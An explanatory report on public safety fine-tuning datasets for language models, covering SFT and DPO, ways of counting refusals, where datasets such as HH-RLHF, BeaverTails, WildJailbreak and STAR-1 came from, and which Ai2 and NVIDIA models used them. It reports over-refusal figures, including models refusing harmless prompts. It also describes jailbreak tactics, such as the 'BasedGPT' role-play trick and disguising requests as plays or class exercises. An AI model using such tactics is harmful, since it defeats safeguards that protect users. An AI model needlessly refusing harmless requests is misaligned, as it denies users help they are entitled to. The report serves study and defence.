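# Public safety fine-tuning datasets for language models: their origins, quality and effect on model behaviour

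## What is a safety fine-tuning dataset, and how does training on one change a model?

A safety fine-tuning dataset is a collection of prompts and answers that developers use to teach a language model which requests to decline and how to decline them. Most of the prompts ask for something harmful, such as help with a burglary. The answers, or the labels attached to them, show what a safe reply looks like. AI companies keep much of this data private, but universities, companies and non-profit institutes have published several collections that anyone can download. Developers who cannot afford to write their own safety data can start from these, so the quality of a few public datasets affects many models.

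### From text predictor to assistant

A language model starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A base model given a question may answer it or may continue with more questions, since web pages do both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the team used the rankings to train it further. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of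 the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

That training did not teach the model when to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that, in most cases, the models followed an instruction even if doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This is to be expected, because if every training example shows a request being fulfilled, nothing in the data marks a harmful request as an exception.

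In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, an open base model from Meta, on 20,000 general-purpose instructions with no safety data. They read its first 50 answers to a set of malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. Some open models do learn to refuse a few requests by accident, because their developers trained them on saved ChatGPT conversations that included refusals.

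### The three forms of safety data

An invented example of a very mild harmful request is "Write a note to my landlord saying the rent cheque got lost in the post. I never sent one."

The simplest form of safety data is a prompt with a model answer. Here the answer might read: "I can't help with a false excuse, but here is a short note asking for another week." Bianchi and colleagues built their safety data this way, using 2,000 questions from an earlier red-teaming dataset (red-teaming means trying to make a model behave badly to find its faults). They had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe answers, most of them refusals, and reviewed the results by hand. Models now write answers for general training data too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, describes replacing answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1.

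A preference pair has two answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". For the landlord prompt, the chosen answer could be the polite refusal above, and the rejected answer could be a note that begins "I posted the cheque last Tuesday".

In the remaining form, each row has a label instead of a recommended answer. The landlord example would contain the prompt, the finished note and the label "unsafe". Data like this usually trains a moderation model, which classifies prompts and answers for other systems. The training set described in *WildGuard* (2024) holds 48,783 prompts without answers and 37,976 prompts with answers. Some are harmful and some harmless, and the answers include both refusals and compliant replies. Developers can convert one form into another, for instance by using only the answers labelled safe as model answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026)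 reports removing rows derived from WildGuard's data from Olmo 3's general training mix, so labelled data had already been used in training an assistant.

A good safety dataset also needs harmless prompts with helpful answers. Some of these are benign contrast prompts, written to resemble harmful ones so that the model learns the difference. *How I Aligned Your Model* explains that without harmless requests, its safety data would have paired short task requests ("Write...", "Explain...") almost only with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse requests because of their phrasing.

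Test data can look exactly like training data, but developers keep test prompts out of training because a model that has already seen a prompt with its answer may reproduce the answer without having learned anything general. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that nobody who supplied training prompts also supplied test prompts. This separation is hard to maintain once datasets are public and people merge, rewrite and republish them.

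### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers to prompts. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the answer opens with "Sorry" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.02, the loss at that token is −log 0.02, or about 3.9; at a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69. The training program adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of examples to lower the loss. After enough batches, the model is more likely to open with a refusal when a prompt resembles the harmful ones in the data, even if that prompt was not in the data. Because every token of the answer counts equally in the loss, the model is also trained to imitate the stock apology and any factual mistakes, along with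 the decision to refuse.

Developers rarely run SFT on safety data alone. They mix it into a much larger set of ordinary instructions, and the two seem to interfere little with each other. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that removing the safety data from another open model's SFT mix lowered its average safety score but left most other skills roughly unchanged.

### Direct preference optimization

Preference pairs call for a different loss. The older approach first trains a separate reward model to score answers as people would, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps a frozen copy of the model, normally as it stood after SFT, as a reference model. For each pair it minimises

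loss = −log σ(β·Δ)

with

Δ = log [π(chosen) / π(rejected)] − log [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)].

Here π(chosen) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole chosen answer, given the prompt, and π_ref is the same for the reference model. Δ is therefore how much more the model being trained favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference model.

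The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues start from a language model that maximises reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the reference. For that model, an answer's reward equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving β·Δ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's actual choice.

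That paper uses β = 0.1 by default. Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so Δ = 0, σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training raises Δ to 10, then β·Δ = 1, σ(1) = 0.731 and the loss falls to 0.313. If Δ instead falls to −10, the loss rises to 1.313. A Δ of 10 means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token in a 100-token answer about 10% likelier is enough to produce this change. Updates shrink as Δ grows because their size is proportional to σ(−β·Δ), which falls from 0.5 at Δ = 0 to 0.27 at Δ = 10. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

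This formula has no term for safety, and the only judgement it uses is which answer was marked "chosen". If both notes to the landlord were lies and a labeller chose the vaguer one, DPO would teach the model to prefer vague lies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found pairs like this in a widely used public dataset, and pairs in another whose rejected answer was safer. Δ can also rise while both answers become less likely, if the rejected one falls faster, and the loss then does not constrain what the model will write instead.

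### Two ways to fail

Harmful compliance is giving a harmful request the help it asks for, and its rate is the share of harmful requests that get such help. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, and its rate is the share of harmless requests refused. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has no harmful compliance. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures both with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones made from them by small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person.

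Some answers fall between refusal and compliance. A model may say that it cannot help and then help anyway, or, when asked how to kill time at an airport, lecture the user about violence before offering suggestions. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusals, counts an answer as fulfilment if it contains substantial material that directly serves the unsafe request, whatever its opening words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle but has a category for partial compliance. Across 16 recent models and 200 harmful prompts, it classed 17% of answers as full compliance and 4% as partial.

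A model can answer a dangerous question without being harmful, for example by giving general information and a warning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers for both compliance and harmfulness, and the compliance scores were generally higher. For their smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions as training went on. The results also depended on the choice of prompts. One model fine-tuned on school mathematics looked safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a different set of harmful prompts.

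### Counting refusals

Researchers count refusals by searching answers for key phrases, having a language model (a "judge model") label them, or having people read them. Röttger and colleagues applied all three methods to the same answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, fully or in part. Key-phrase search cannot distinguish full refusals from partial ones.

| Model and prompts | Human labels | Key phrases | GPT-4 as judge |
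|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, harmless | 59.6 | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| Mistral 7B, harmless | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4, harmless | 8.4 | 13.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, harmful | 100 | 98 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B, harmful | 36 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4, harmful | 99.5 | 96 | 88 |

All three methods rank the models in roughly the same order, but the refusal rates they produce differ greatly. Comparing refusal rates across studies therefore requires checking how each was measured.

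Key-phrase search flags answers that contain wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It is free and reproducible, and it works well on models that refuse in stock phrases, as GPT-4 did. It works badly on models that decline in their own words, which is why it found so few of Mistral's refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a 31-phrase list missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human readers found in 200 answers from 32 models. False positives are rarer, but the search counted GPT-4's reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that base models do not reliably produce the stock wording, so a low refusal count for a base model may partly reflect how it words its answers.

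Judge models usually match human labels better than key-phrase search does. SORRY-Bench measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Key-phrase search scored 0.37, GPT-4o 0.79, and small models fine-tuned for the task about 0.81. GPT-5.5, the judge Li and colleagues used more recently, matched the human verdict on compliance in 95 of 100 answers.

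Judge models make stranger errors, though. Some refuse to give a verdict. Llama 3 8B did this so often when asked to reason step by step about harmful exchanges that its kappa fell to −0.51. Others respond to surface features. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed 11 judges pairs of identical answers, one with an apology added in front, and asked which was safer. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the copy with the apology by a net 97 percentage points. They also found that judges that agreed closely with human labels were not reliably better at ignoring such features, so a high kappa is only partial evidence that a judge can be trusted. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of models' cultural knowledge, people reread 500 responses that a small judge model had labelled refusals and found that 136 contained a substantive answer.

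A safety classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard, which labels answers safe or unsafe, is poorly suited to measuring over-refusal because a needless refusal is still safe. It can also label useless but harmless answers unsafe. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, the models answered every prompt, including harmful ones, with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters unsafe.

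Researchers check the other methods against human labels, which are expensive, so the checks are small. The human readers are often the researchers themselves, as in XSTest, SORRY-Bench and Li and colleagues' study, and people who wrote the definitions together tend to agree on how to apply them. Even so, some answers are ambiguous. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of three judge models with three human readers on 50 answers. The panel disagreed with the human majority on five answers, and the humans had split two to one on all five. Whether a model refused is still one of the easier things to label. Two readers of the XSTest answers agreed 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the model, while Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, whose work included ranking answers from better to worse, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

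## Where did the public datasets come from, and what do they contain?

Researchers have published safety data for conversational systems since 2019, before any assistant like ChatGPT existed. In 2022 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released tens of thousands of conversations in which paid workers tried to get its models to produce harmful responses. Many later datasets pair those workers' prompts with new answers. In some of the largest recent collections, language models wrote the prompts as well as the answers.

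Paul Röttger, a researcher at Bocconi University and the first author of XSTest, maintains *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, a website that records each dataset's size, authorship and licence. The table uses its figures for the main datasets that developers can use to train an assistant. Crowdworkers are people who do small paid tasks online.

| Dataset | Published | Size | Who or what wrote it | Licence |
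|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 2019 | 24,850 conversations | Crowdworkers | CC BY-NC |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 2022 | 44,849 pairs | Prompts: crowdworkers. Answers: Anthropic models | MIT |
| SaFeRDialogues | 2022 | 7,881 conversations | Crowdworkers, continuing older unsafe chats | MIT |
| Anthropic red-team attempts | 2022 | 38,961 conversations | Prompts: crowdworkers. Answers: Anthropic models | MIT |
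| ProsocialDialog | 2022 | 58,137 conversations | Openings: GPT-3. Replies: crowdworkers | MIT |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | 333,963 exchanges | Prompts: from Anthropic's red-team attempts. Answers: a model | CC BY-NC |
| Bianchi and colleagues' training set | 2023 | 2,000 exchanges | Prompts: from Anthropic's red-team attempts. Answers: GPT-3.5-turbo | CC BY-NC |
| UltraSafety | 2024 | 3,000 prompts | Models, starting from two test sets | MIT |
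| CoCoNot | 2024 | 12,478 prompts | People wrote the first prompts and models expanded them | MIT |
| WildJailbreak | 2024 | 261,534 exchanges | Models | ODC BY |

The MIT and ODC BY licences allow commercial use, and CC BY-NC forbids it.

### Chatbot data, 2019 to 2022

Facebook (now Meta) built EmpatheticDialogues to make chatbots more empathetic. In each conversation, one crowdworker describes an emotional situation and another responds. The dataset has nothing to do with refusing requests. Chatbots at the time were hardly capable of helping anyone commit a crime, so safety mostly meant not insulting or upsetting people.

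ParlAI Dialogue Safety, also from 2019, is closer to red-teaming. It has 90,000 entries, collected over three rounds. Some crowdworkers wrote their messages in isolation, while others wrote theirs to defeat a model. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), from 2021, extended the adversarial approach to whole conversations. Crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say something unsafe, and several people then checked the result. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) puts BAD at about 5,000 conversations, with chatbots of at most 2.7 billion parameters. Röttger's catalogue lists 78,874 conversations, but that is more likely the number of individual messages.

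BAD shows how chatbots fail but not what they should have said. Two datasets from 2022 provide such examples. For SaFeRDialogues, Meta took unsafe conversations from BAD and had crowdworkers write replies that recover from the failure. For ProsocialDialog, GPT-3 wrote problematic opening messages and American crowdworkers answered them with constructive feedback based on social norms. Later datasets usually reversed these roles, with people (or other models) supplying the harmful prompts and a model writing the safe answers.

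### Anthropic's red-teaming data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the preference pairs now known as HH-RLHF in two separate sets. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two answers. For the harmlessness data, which developers use as safety data, crowdworkers tried to make the model give harmful answers.

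The worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack. The instructions were to get the model "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" while sticking to one subject and avoiding obvious profanity. After each message from the worker, the model produced two answers and the worker picked the *more* harmful one. The conversation continued from that answer, usually for no more than four rounds. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

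Showing the worker two answers per round gave them two chances to catch the model misbehaving and produced a comparison that could train another model. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons where the worker had expressed only the weakest possible preference. For training, they reversed the remaining choices, so that the answer the worker had not chosen became the preferred one.

Suppose a worker asks for a note to a landlord about a lost rent cheque, and the model offers a convincing lie and a clumsy one. The worker picks the convincing lie as the more harmful. The dataset marks the clumsy lie as "chosen", but the conversation continues from the convincing one, so every later pair in that conversation follows an exchange in which the assistant gave the worse answer. Bai and colleagues did this on purpose, to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. They also thought it was a poor way to teach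 good behaviour, and advised anyone training a harmless model to have workers pick the better answer instead.

The answers in about 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons came from a 52-billion-parameter model that had never been trained on harmlessness preferences. Anthropic had only trained it to respond as it would if prompted with sample dialogues of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Another 2,000 or so comparisons used a version that generated several answers (most often 16) and offered the best according to a preference model. The team collected no red-teaming comparisons from the models it later trained with reinforcement learning. A "chosen" answer in this data is therefore the better of two attempts by a weak early assistant, and may still be bad.

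Anthropic also did not tell the workers what "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues left that to the workers' intuition, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not test whether the workers' choices were consistent. When Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 comparisons from the helpfulness and harmlessness data, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

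Ganguli and colleagues describe the other Anthropic release, which came out of the same work. It contains 38,961 complete attack conversations and the workers' success ratings, but no preferred answers. The attacks targeted four types of model at three sizes. Nearly half (17,739) were on the largest size of the model whose only safety measure was the sample dialogues, because Anthropic needed the comparisons from those attacks to train its preference model. About 7,900 were on models trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. No earlier public dataset had included attacks on such models.

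Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a survey, about four in five were white, and almost two thirds had a degree, compared with one third of the US population. Most were paid by the task, at $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, so they earned more per hour if they worked quickly. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting name for a group, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult.

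Reviewers tagged 1,000 of the attacks with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism came up less often, perhaps partly because Anthropic had encouraged workers to choose topics they could tolerate.

The released data also lacks some types of attack entirely. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. The data also has no attacks that ask the model to play a malevolent character, which Anthropic's own staff had used to get harmful answers. Someone training a model on these prompts today would need other data to cover both types.

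The team hesitated to publish the conversations because they could also be used to train a more harmful model. It decided that the benefit to researchers outweighed this risk, and filtered out possible personal information before release. The model appeared to have invented some of that information, such as addresses, but social security numbers were harder to verify, so the team was cautious.

### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

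Researchers at Peking University published BeaverTails in 2023. Unlike HH-RLHF, it has a safety label for each answer. The researchers took 16,851 prompts from Anthropic's red-team attempts and had a model answer them again. An average of 3.34 crowdworkers then labelled each exchange for safety under 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse. The dataset contains 333,963 exchanges, but it is less varied than it looks because each prompt appears in about 20 of them on average.

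PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same university, contains pairs of answers that labellers compared twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two judgements often conflict, because a flat refusal can be the safest answer and the least helpful. Bai and colleagues had already found in their own data that a preference model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance at predicting the other, although a model trained on a mixture learned both. With two labels per pair, developers can decide how to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness.

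### The moderation sets and CoCoNot

Several of the best-known collections from 2024 came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. One is CoCoNot, which covers five categories of request that a model should not simply carry out. Some involve no danger, such as questions nobody could answer. People wrote the first prompts and language models expanded them. CoCoNot also has a separate contrast set of requests that a model should fulfil.

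WildGuardMix is the moderation dataset used to train and test WildGuard. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) describes it as 92,000 labelled examples covering 13 categories of risk. People labelled the 5,299 examples that Ai2 set aside for testing. Separate labels record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Earlier moderation data mostly left out refusal labels, which developers need to find over-refusals.

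The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes moderation data too, under the names Aegis and Nemotron. Röttger's catalogue includes the first Aegis set among its specialised datasets. Mindgard, a security company that uses the second version for testing, says it has 33,416 labelled exchanges between people and language models, 30,007 of them for training. This version is also called Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, and its CC BY 4.0 licence permits commercial use if the user credits NVIDIA.

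### WildJailbreak

Many red-team prompts ask openly for something harmful. Ai2 built WildJailbreak to train models against adversarial prompts, which disguise the request. Writing such prompts by hand is slow, and a small group of writers will think of only a limited range of tricks, so Ai2 collected tricks from real users and had models write the prompts.

Dziri explains that the team started with records of real conversations between people and chatbots, and extracted 105,000 tactics that users had devised to get past safety training. A tactic is the trick itself, separate from what the user wanted. In one example, the user tells ChatGPT to answer first as itself and then as "BasedGPT", a character with no concern for law or ethics.

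A program then drew a few tactics from the collection, and a model combined them with a plainly harmful request to write a new prompt. One such request was for a Twitter thread in which a fake expert claims that vaccines cause autism. Depending on the tactics, the same request could become a scene in a play or a class exercise. This method found up to 4.5 times as many distinct, successful attacks as earlier automatic methods.

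WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts for contrast. Some are plain questions that only sound dangerous. Others use the same kinds of tactics as the attacks, so that a model trained on the data does not learn to refuse all role-play. A model wrote the answers, declining the harmful requests and helping with the harmless ones.

The prompts therefore combine real users' tactics in new ways, and no user typed the prompts themselves. The chats date from mid-2024 or earlier, so people devised these tactics against the chatbots of that period.

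### STAR-1

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate thoughts before they answer. Datasets like WildJailbreak contain example answers but no examples of how to reason about a harmful request. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before answering, but kept the data private. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public dataset of 1,000 examples based on OpenAI's idea. SafeChain, an earlier public dataset, has 40,000 examples with reasoning, but that reasoning does not refer to explicit policies.

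The team gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing sources, including BeaverTails and several test sets, and wrote almost no new prompts. Some instructions came from people, some from models and some from templates. Many were near-copies, so the team removed duplicates by comparing shared word sequences, weighted word counts and sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). This left 40,961 instructions, fewer than 8% of the original number.

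Wang and colleagues then drew up policies for eight categories of harm:

- harassment, hate and discrimination
- sexual content
- violence
- self-harm
- criminal behaviour
- misinformation
- privacy
- intellectual property

The policies are based on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states an objective and gives rules for responding. The privacy policy, for example, requires a refusal when a user wants to leak someone's personal information, and elsewhere calls for anonymizing such information.

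GPT-4o assigned each instruction to one or more categories. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, received each instruction with the matching policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Each example in the finished dataset contains the instruction, the reasoning and the answer but not the policy, so a model trained on the data has to learn to recall the rules without seeing them.

GPT-4o also graded the results from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether the reasoning and answer were safe, whether they applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was logical and consistent with the answer. Wang and colleagues kept only the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three. This strict filter probably favours clear-cut cases, because responses to borderline requests are more likely to lose marks.

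The last step brought the number down to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources. For each example x, the program calculated

P(x) = p_s(x) · p_c(x),

where p_s is the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source as x, and p_c is the share in the same harm category. If either share was below average, P was set to zero. The program removed the example with the highest P, recalculated, and repeated this until 1,000 remained. An example whose source supplied 20% of the data and whose category made up 30% would score 0.06, so it would go before one with shares of 15% and 20%, which would score 0.03.

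All 1,000 prompts are harmful instructions, with no benign prompts for contrast. Models did all the sorting, answering and grading, so if GPT-4o's standard for a good refusal is wrong, no later step would correct it.

### The SafetyPrompts review

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets that appeared between June 2018 and 17 December 2024. It defined safety broadly, including tests of social bias and moral judgement as well as collections of harmful requests. It excluded images, audio and data for models that only write code, and covered only datasets that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face, the two main sites for sharing them.

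The team began in January 2024 with 44 datasets it already knew about and listed them on a website. Researchers who saw the site advertised on Twitter and Reddit suggested another 51. The team then checked the papers behind those 95 datasets for references to others, and repeated this for each new dataset, which added 49. Two of the authors assessed every candidate. A keyword search would not have worked, because terms like "language model" and "safety" return thousands of papers and still miss relevant datasets that aren't described with the word "safety".

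Of the 144 datasets in the review, 112 (77.8%) exist only to test models. Just six consist of good interactions made for training: EmpatheticDialogues, SaFeRDialogues, ProsocialDialog, the 2,000 examples by Bianchi and colleagues, UltraSafety and WildJailbreak. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are not among the six because they contain bad answers alongside better ones. Developers can still train on both, so there is more usable public data than the figure of six suggests.

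Of the datasets in the review, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and 16 combine English with other languages. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English. Röttger and colleagues see the predominance of English as a risk to people who use models in other languages, and note that ideas of what is safe differ between cultures. Their search may have missed some non-English datasets because it relied partly on English-speaking social media, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

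Of the 102 datasets published since the start of 2023, 21 (20.6%) are fully synthetic, meaning that models wrote all the prompts or questions, most often some version of GPT-3.5. Many more are partly synthetic. For example, BeaverTails combines human prompts with a model's answers, and CoCoNot uses models to expand a set of prompts that people wrote. About half of all the datasets are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few record people talking to a model of their own accord, and Röttger and colleagues doubt that templates and generated prompts capture the "messiness" of real use.

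Universities and non-profits produced 69 of the datasets (47.9%) by themselves, companies produced 30 (20.8%), and the two groups worked together on the other 45. Stanford and Ai2 each contributed to 15, Berkeley to 14, Meta to 13 and Anthropic to nine. Of the 20 organisations that contributed to the most datasets, 16 are American. The others are Oxford, Tsinghua University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Bocconi, where three of the review's four authors work. Bocconi contributed to 11 datasets, which may be partly because the authors started their search with datasets they already knew.

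By 4 April 2025 Röttger's catalogue had grown from 144 datasets to 149. All five additions are for testing:

- HarmEval has 550 unsafe questions and instructions.
- PHTest has 3,260 harmless prompts that look harmful, to measure over-refusal.
- PolygloToxicityPrompts tests whether models continue unfinished documents in a toxic way, in 17 languages.
- ImplicitBias and DifferenceAwareness test how models treat different social groups.

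PHTest and PolygloToxicityPrompts came out in the autumn of 2024, so the review does not include them. PKU-SafeRLHF was still missing from the catalogue in April 2025, so the count is incomplete even for training data.

### Shared prompts

Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets from 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. They regard this increase in reuse as a sign that the field is maturing. Reuse also means that datasets with different names and publishers can contain the same prompts.

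Anthropic's red-team attempts are the clearest example of reuse. At least six later datasets drew prompts from them, according to Röttger's catalogue. BeaverTails and the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues provide training data, while the other four (ALERT, HEx-PHI, AttaQ and FFT) are tests. BeaverTails in turn supplied prompts to STAR-1 and to two more tests, CoSafe and SG-Bench. A good part of the public data for teaching and measuring refusal therefore derives from prompts that a few dozen American crowdworkers wrote in or before 2022.

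Test prompts have also moved into training data. UltraSafety is based on two test sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and STAR-1's sources include three more, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and ALERT. Wang and colleagues evaluated their models partly on JBB-Behaviors, which includes some prompts from HarmBench. Anyone who trains on STAR-1 and tests on JBB-Behaviors should first check for prompts that appear in both.

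A dataset's licence does not always match those of its sources. Anthropic released its red-team attempts under the permissive MIT licence, but BeaverTails, which uses the same prompts, forbids commercial use. SimpleSafetyTests and ALERT also forbid it. It is unclear how far such restrictions apply to prompts reused in a new dataset, and a company that wants to train a product on STAR-1 would also have to consider the terms of the dataset's sources. Of the 144 datasets in the review, 15 prohibit commercial use and another 15 had no stated licence.

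The datasets also use different harm categories. BeaverTails has 14, WildGuardMix has 13 and STAR-1 has eight. Reviewers of the attacks in Anthropic's dataset had 20 topic tags but still often chose "other". Developers who merge datasets have to sort the prompts again, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. *RedBench*, a 2026 collection, likewise re-sorted 29,362 prompts from 37 test sets into 22 categories.

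## Which models were trained on public safety data?

*Tulu 3* notes that on 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on ChatBotArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, came with published fine-tuning data. Firm evidence about which models were trained on which datasets therefore comes mainly from Ai2 and NVIDIA. Both name the safety datasets they use, and their lists have no dataset in common.

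### Ai2: Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Tülu 3 is a series of assistants that Ai2 built in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Its safety data comes from three of Ai2's datasets: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Ai2 used about a fifth of WildJailbreak and more than half of WildGuardMix's training examples. It generally kept existing answers if people or leading models had written them. The answers in WildGuardMix came from weaker models, so Ai2 had GPT-4o write new ones.

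Ai2 both trained and fine-tuned the base models for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* describes one of its fine-tuning mixtures as an extension of OLMo 2's. The safety prompt counts in that mixture are within 2% of Tülu 3's, so OLMo 2 almost certainly used the same safety prompts as Tülu 3.

Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Ai2 fine-tuned both on data it calls Dolci. The table gives the number of prompts from each safety dataset and their combined share of the mixture.

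| Mixture | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | Share | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 10,983 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 11.8% | Existing answers, or new ones from GPT-4o |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 10,983 | 26,356 | 26,356 | 15.0% | Tülu 3 and other models, ranked by a judge model |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT | 10,227 | 38,315 | 41,100 | 4.0% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 927 | 5,338 | 5,616 | 5.9% | Chosen: Qwen 3 32B. Rejected: Qwen 3 0.6B |
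| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 10,957 | 49,373 | 49,965 | 5.1% | Existing answers, with GPT-4.1 replacing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 2,203 | 12,037 | 12,431 | 10.3% | The same two Qwen models, plus a larger pool ranked by GPT-4.1 |

The 32B Think model used slightly fewer SFT prompts than the 7B model. The Tülu 3 DPO figures cover all model sizes, and no single model used every prompt. The share of safety data in SFT fell mainly because Ai2 added a lot of other data, such as maths, code and tool use. Olmo 3's final training stage, reinforcement learning, used prompts for maths, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety portion.

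These mixtures used nearly the same prompts with very different answers, and the resulting models behaved very differently. After SFT, the 7B Think model refused 23.4% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set, while the 7B Instruct model refused 80.9%. The answers may not explain the whole gap, because only one of the models reasons before answering. Ai2 also started the Instruct model from the Think model, so the Instruct model was trained on most of the safety prompts twice, with different answers. Still, a reader who knows that a developer "trained on WildJailbreak" can infer little about what the model learned without also knowing who wrote the answers.

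In the preference pairs for the Think model, Ai2 always marked the answer from the larger Qwen model, Qwen 3 32B, as "chosen", without comparing the two answers. Ai2 reasoned that the model can learn from a clear gap in quality even if neither answer is excellent. This is reasonable for mathematics, where the larger model is usually better. But when Qwen 3 32B reasons first, it refuses only 12.6% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set, so many of the "chosen" answers to WildJailbreak's harmful training prompts probably comply.

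The Instruct mixture includes pairs made the same way, with the reasoning turned off. In the 32B Instruct model, the DPO stage cut refusals of the harmful test prompts from 83.5% to 51.5% and refusals of the harmless ones from 13.1% to 0.4%.

### NVIDIA: the Nemotron models

NVIDIA has used the same four sources of safety prompts in at least three assistants. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2 (the second Aegis set), Gretel Safety Alignment v1, Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K. The SFT data contained about 2,000 safety examples, compared with 1.5 million for general conversation.

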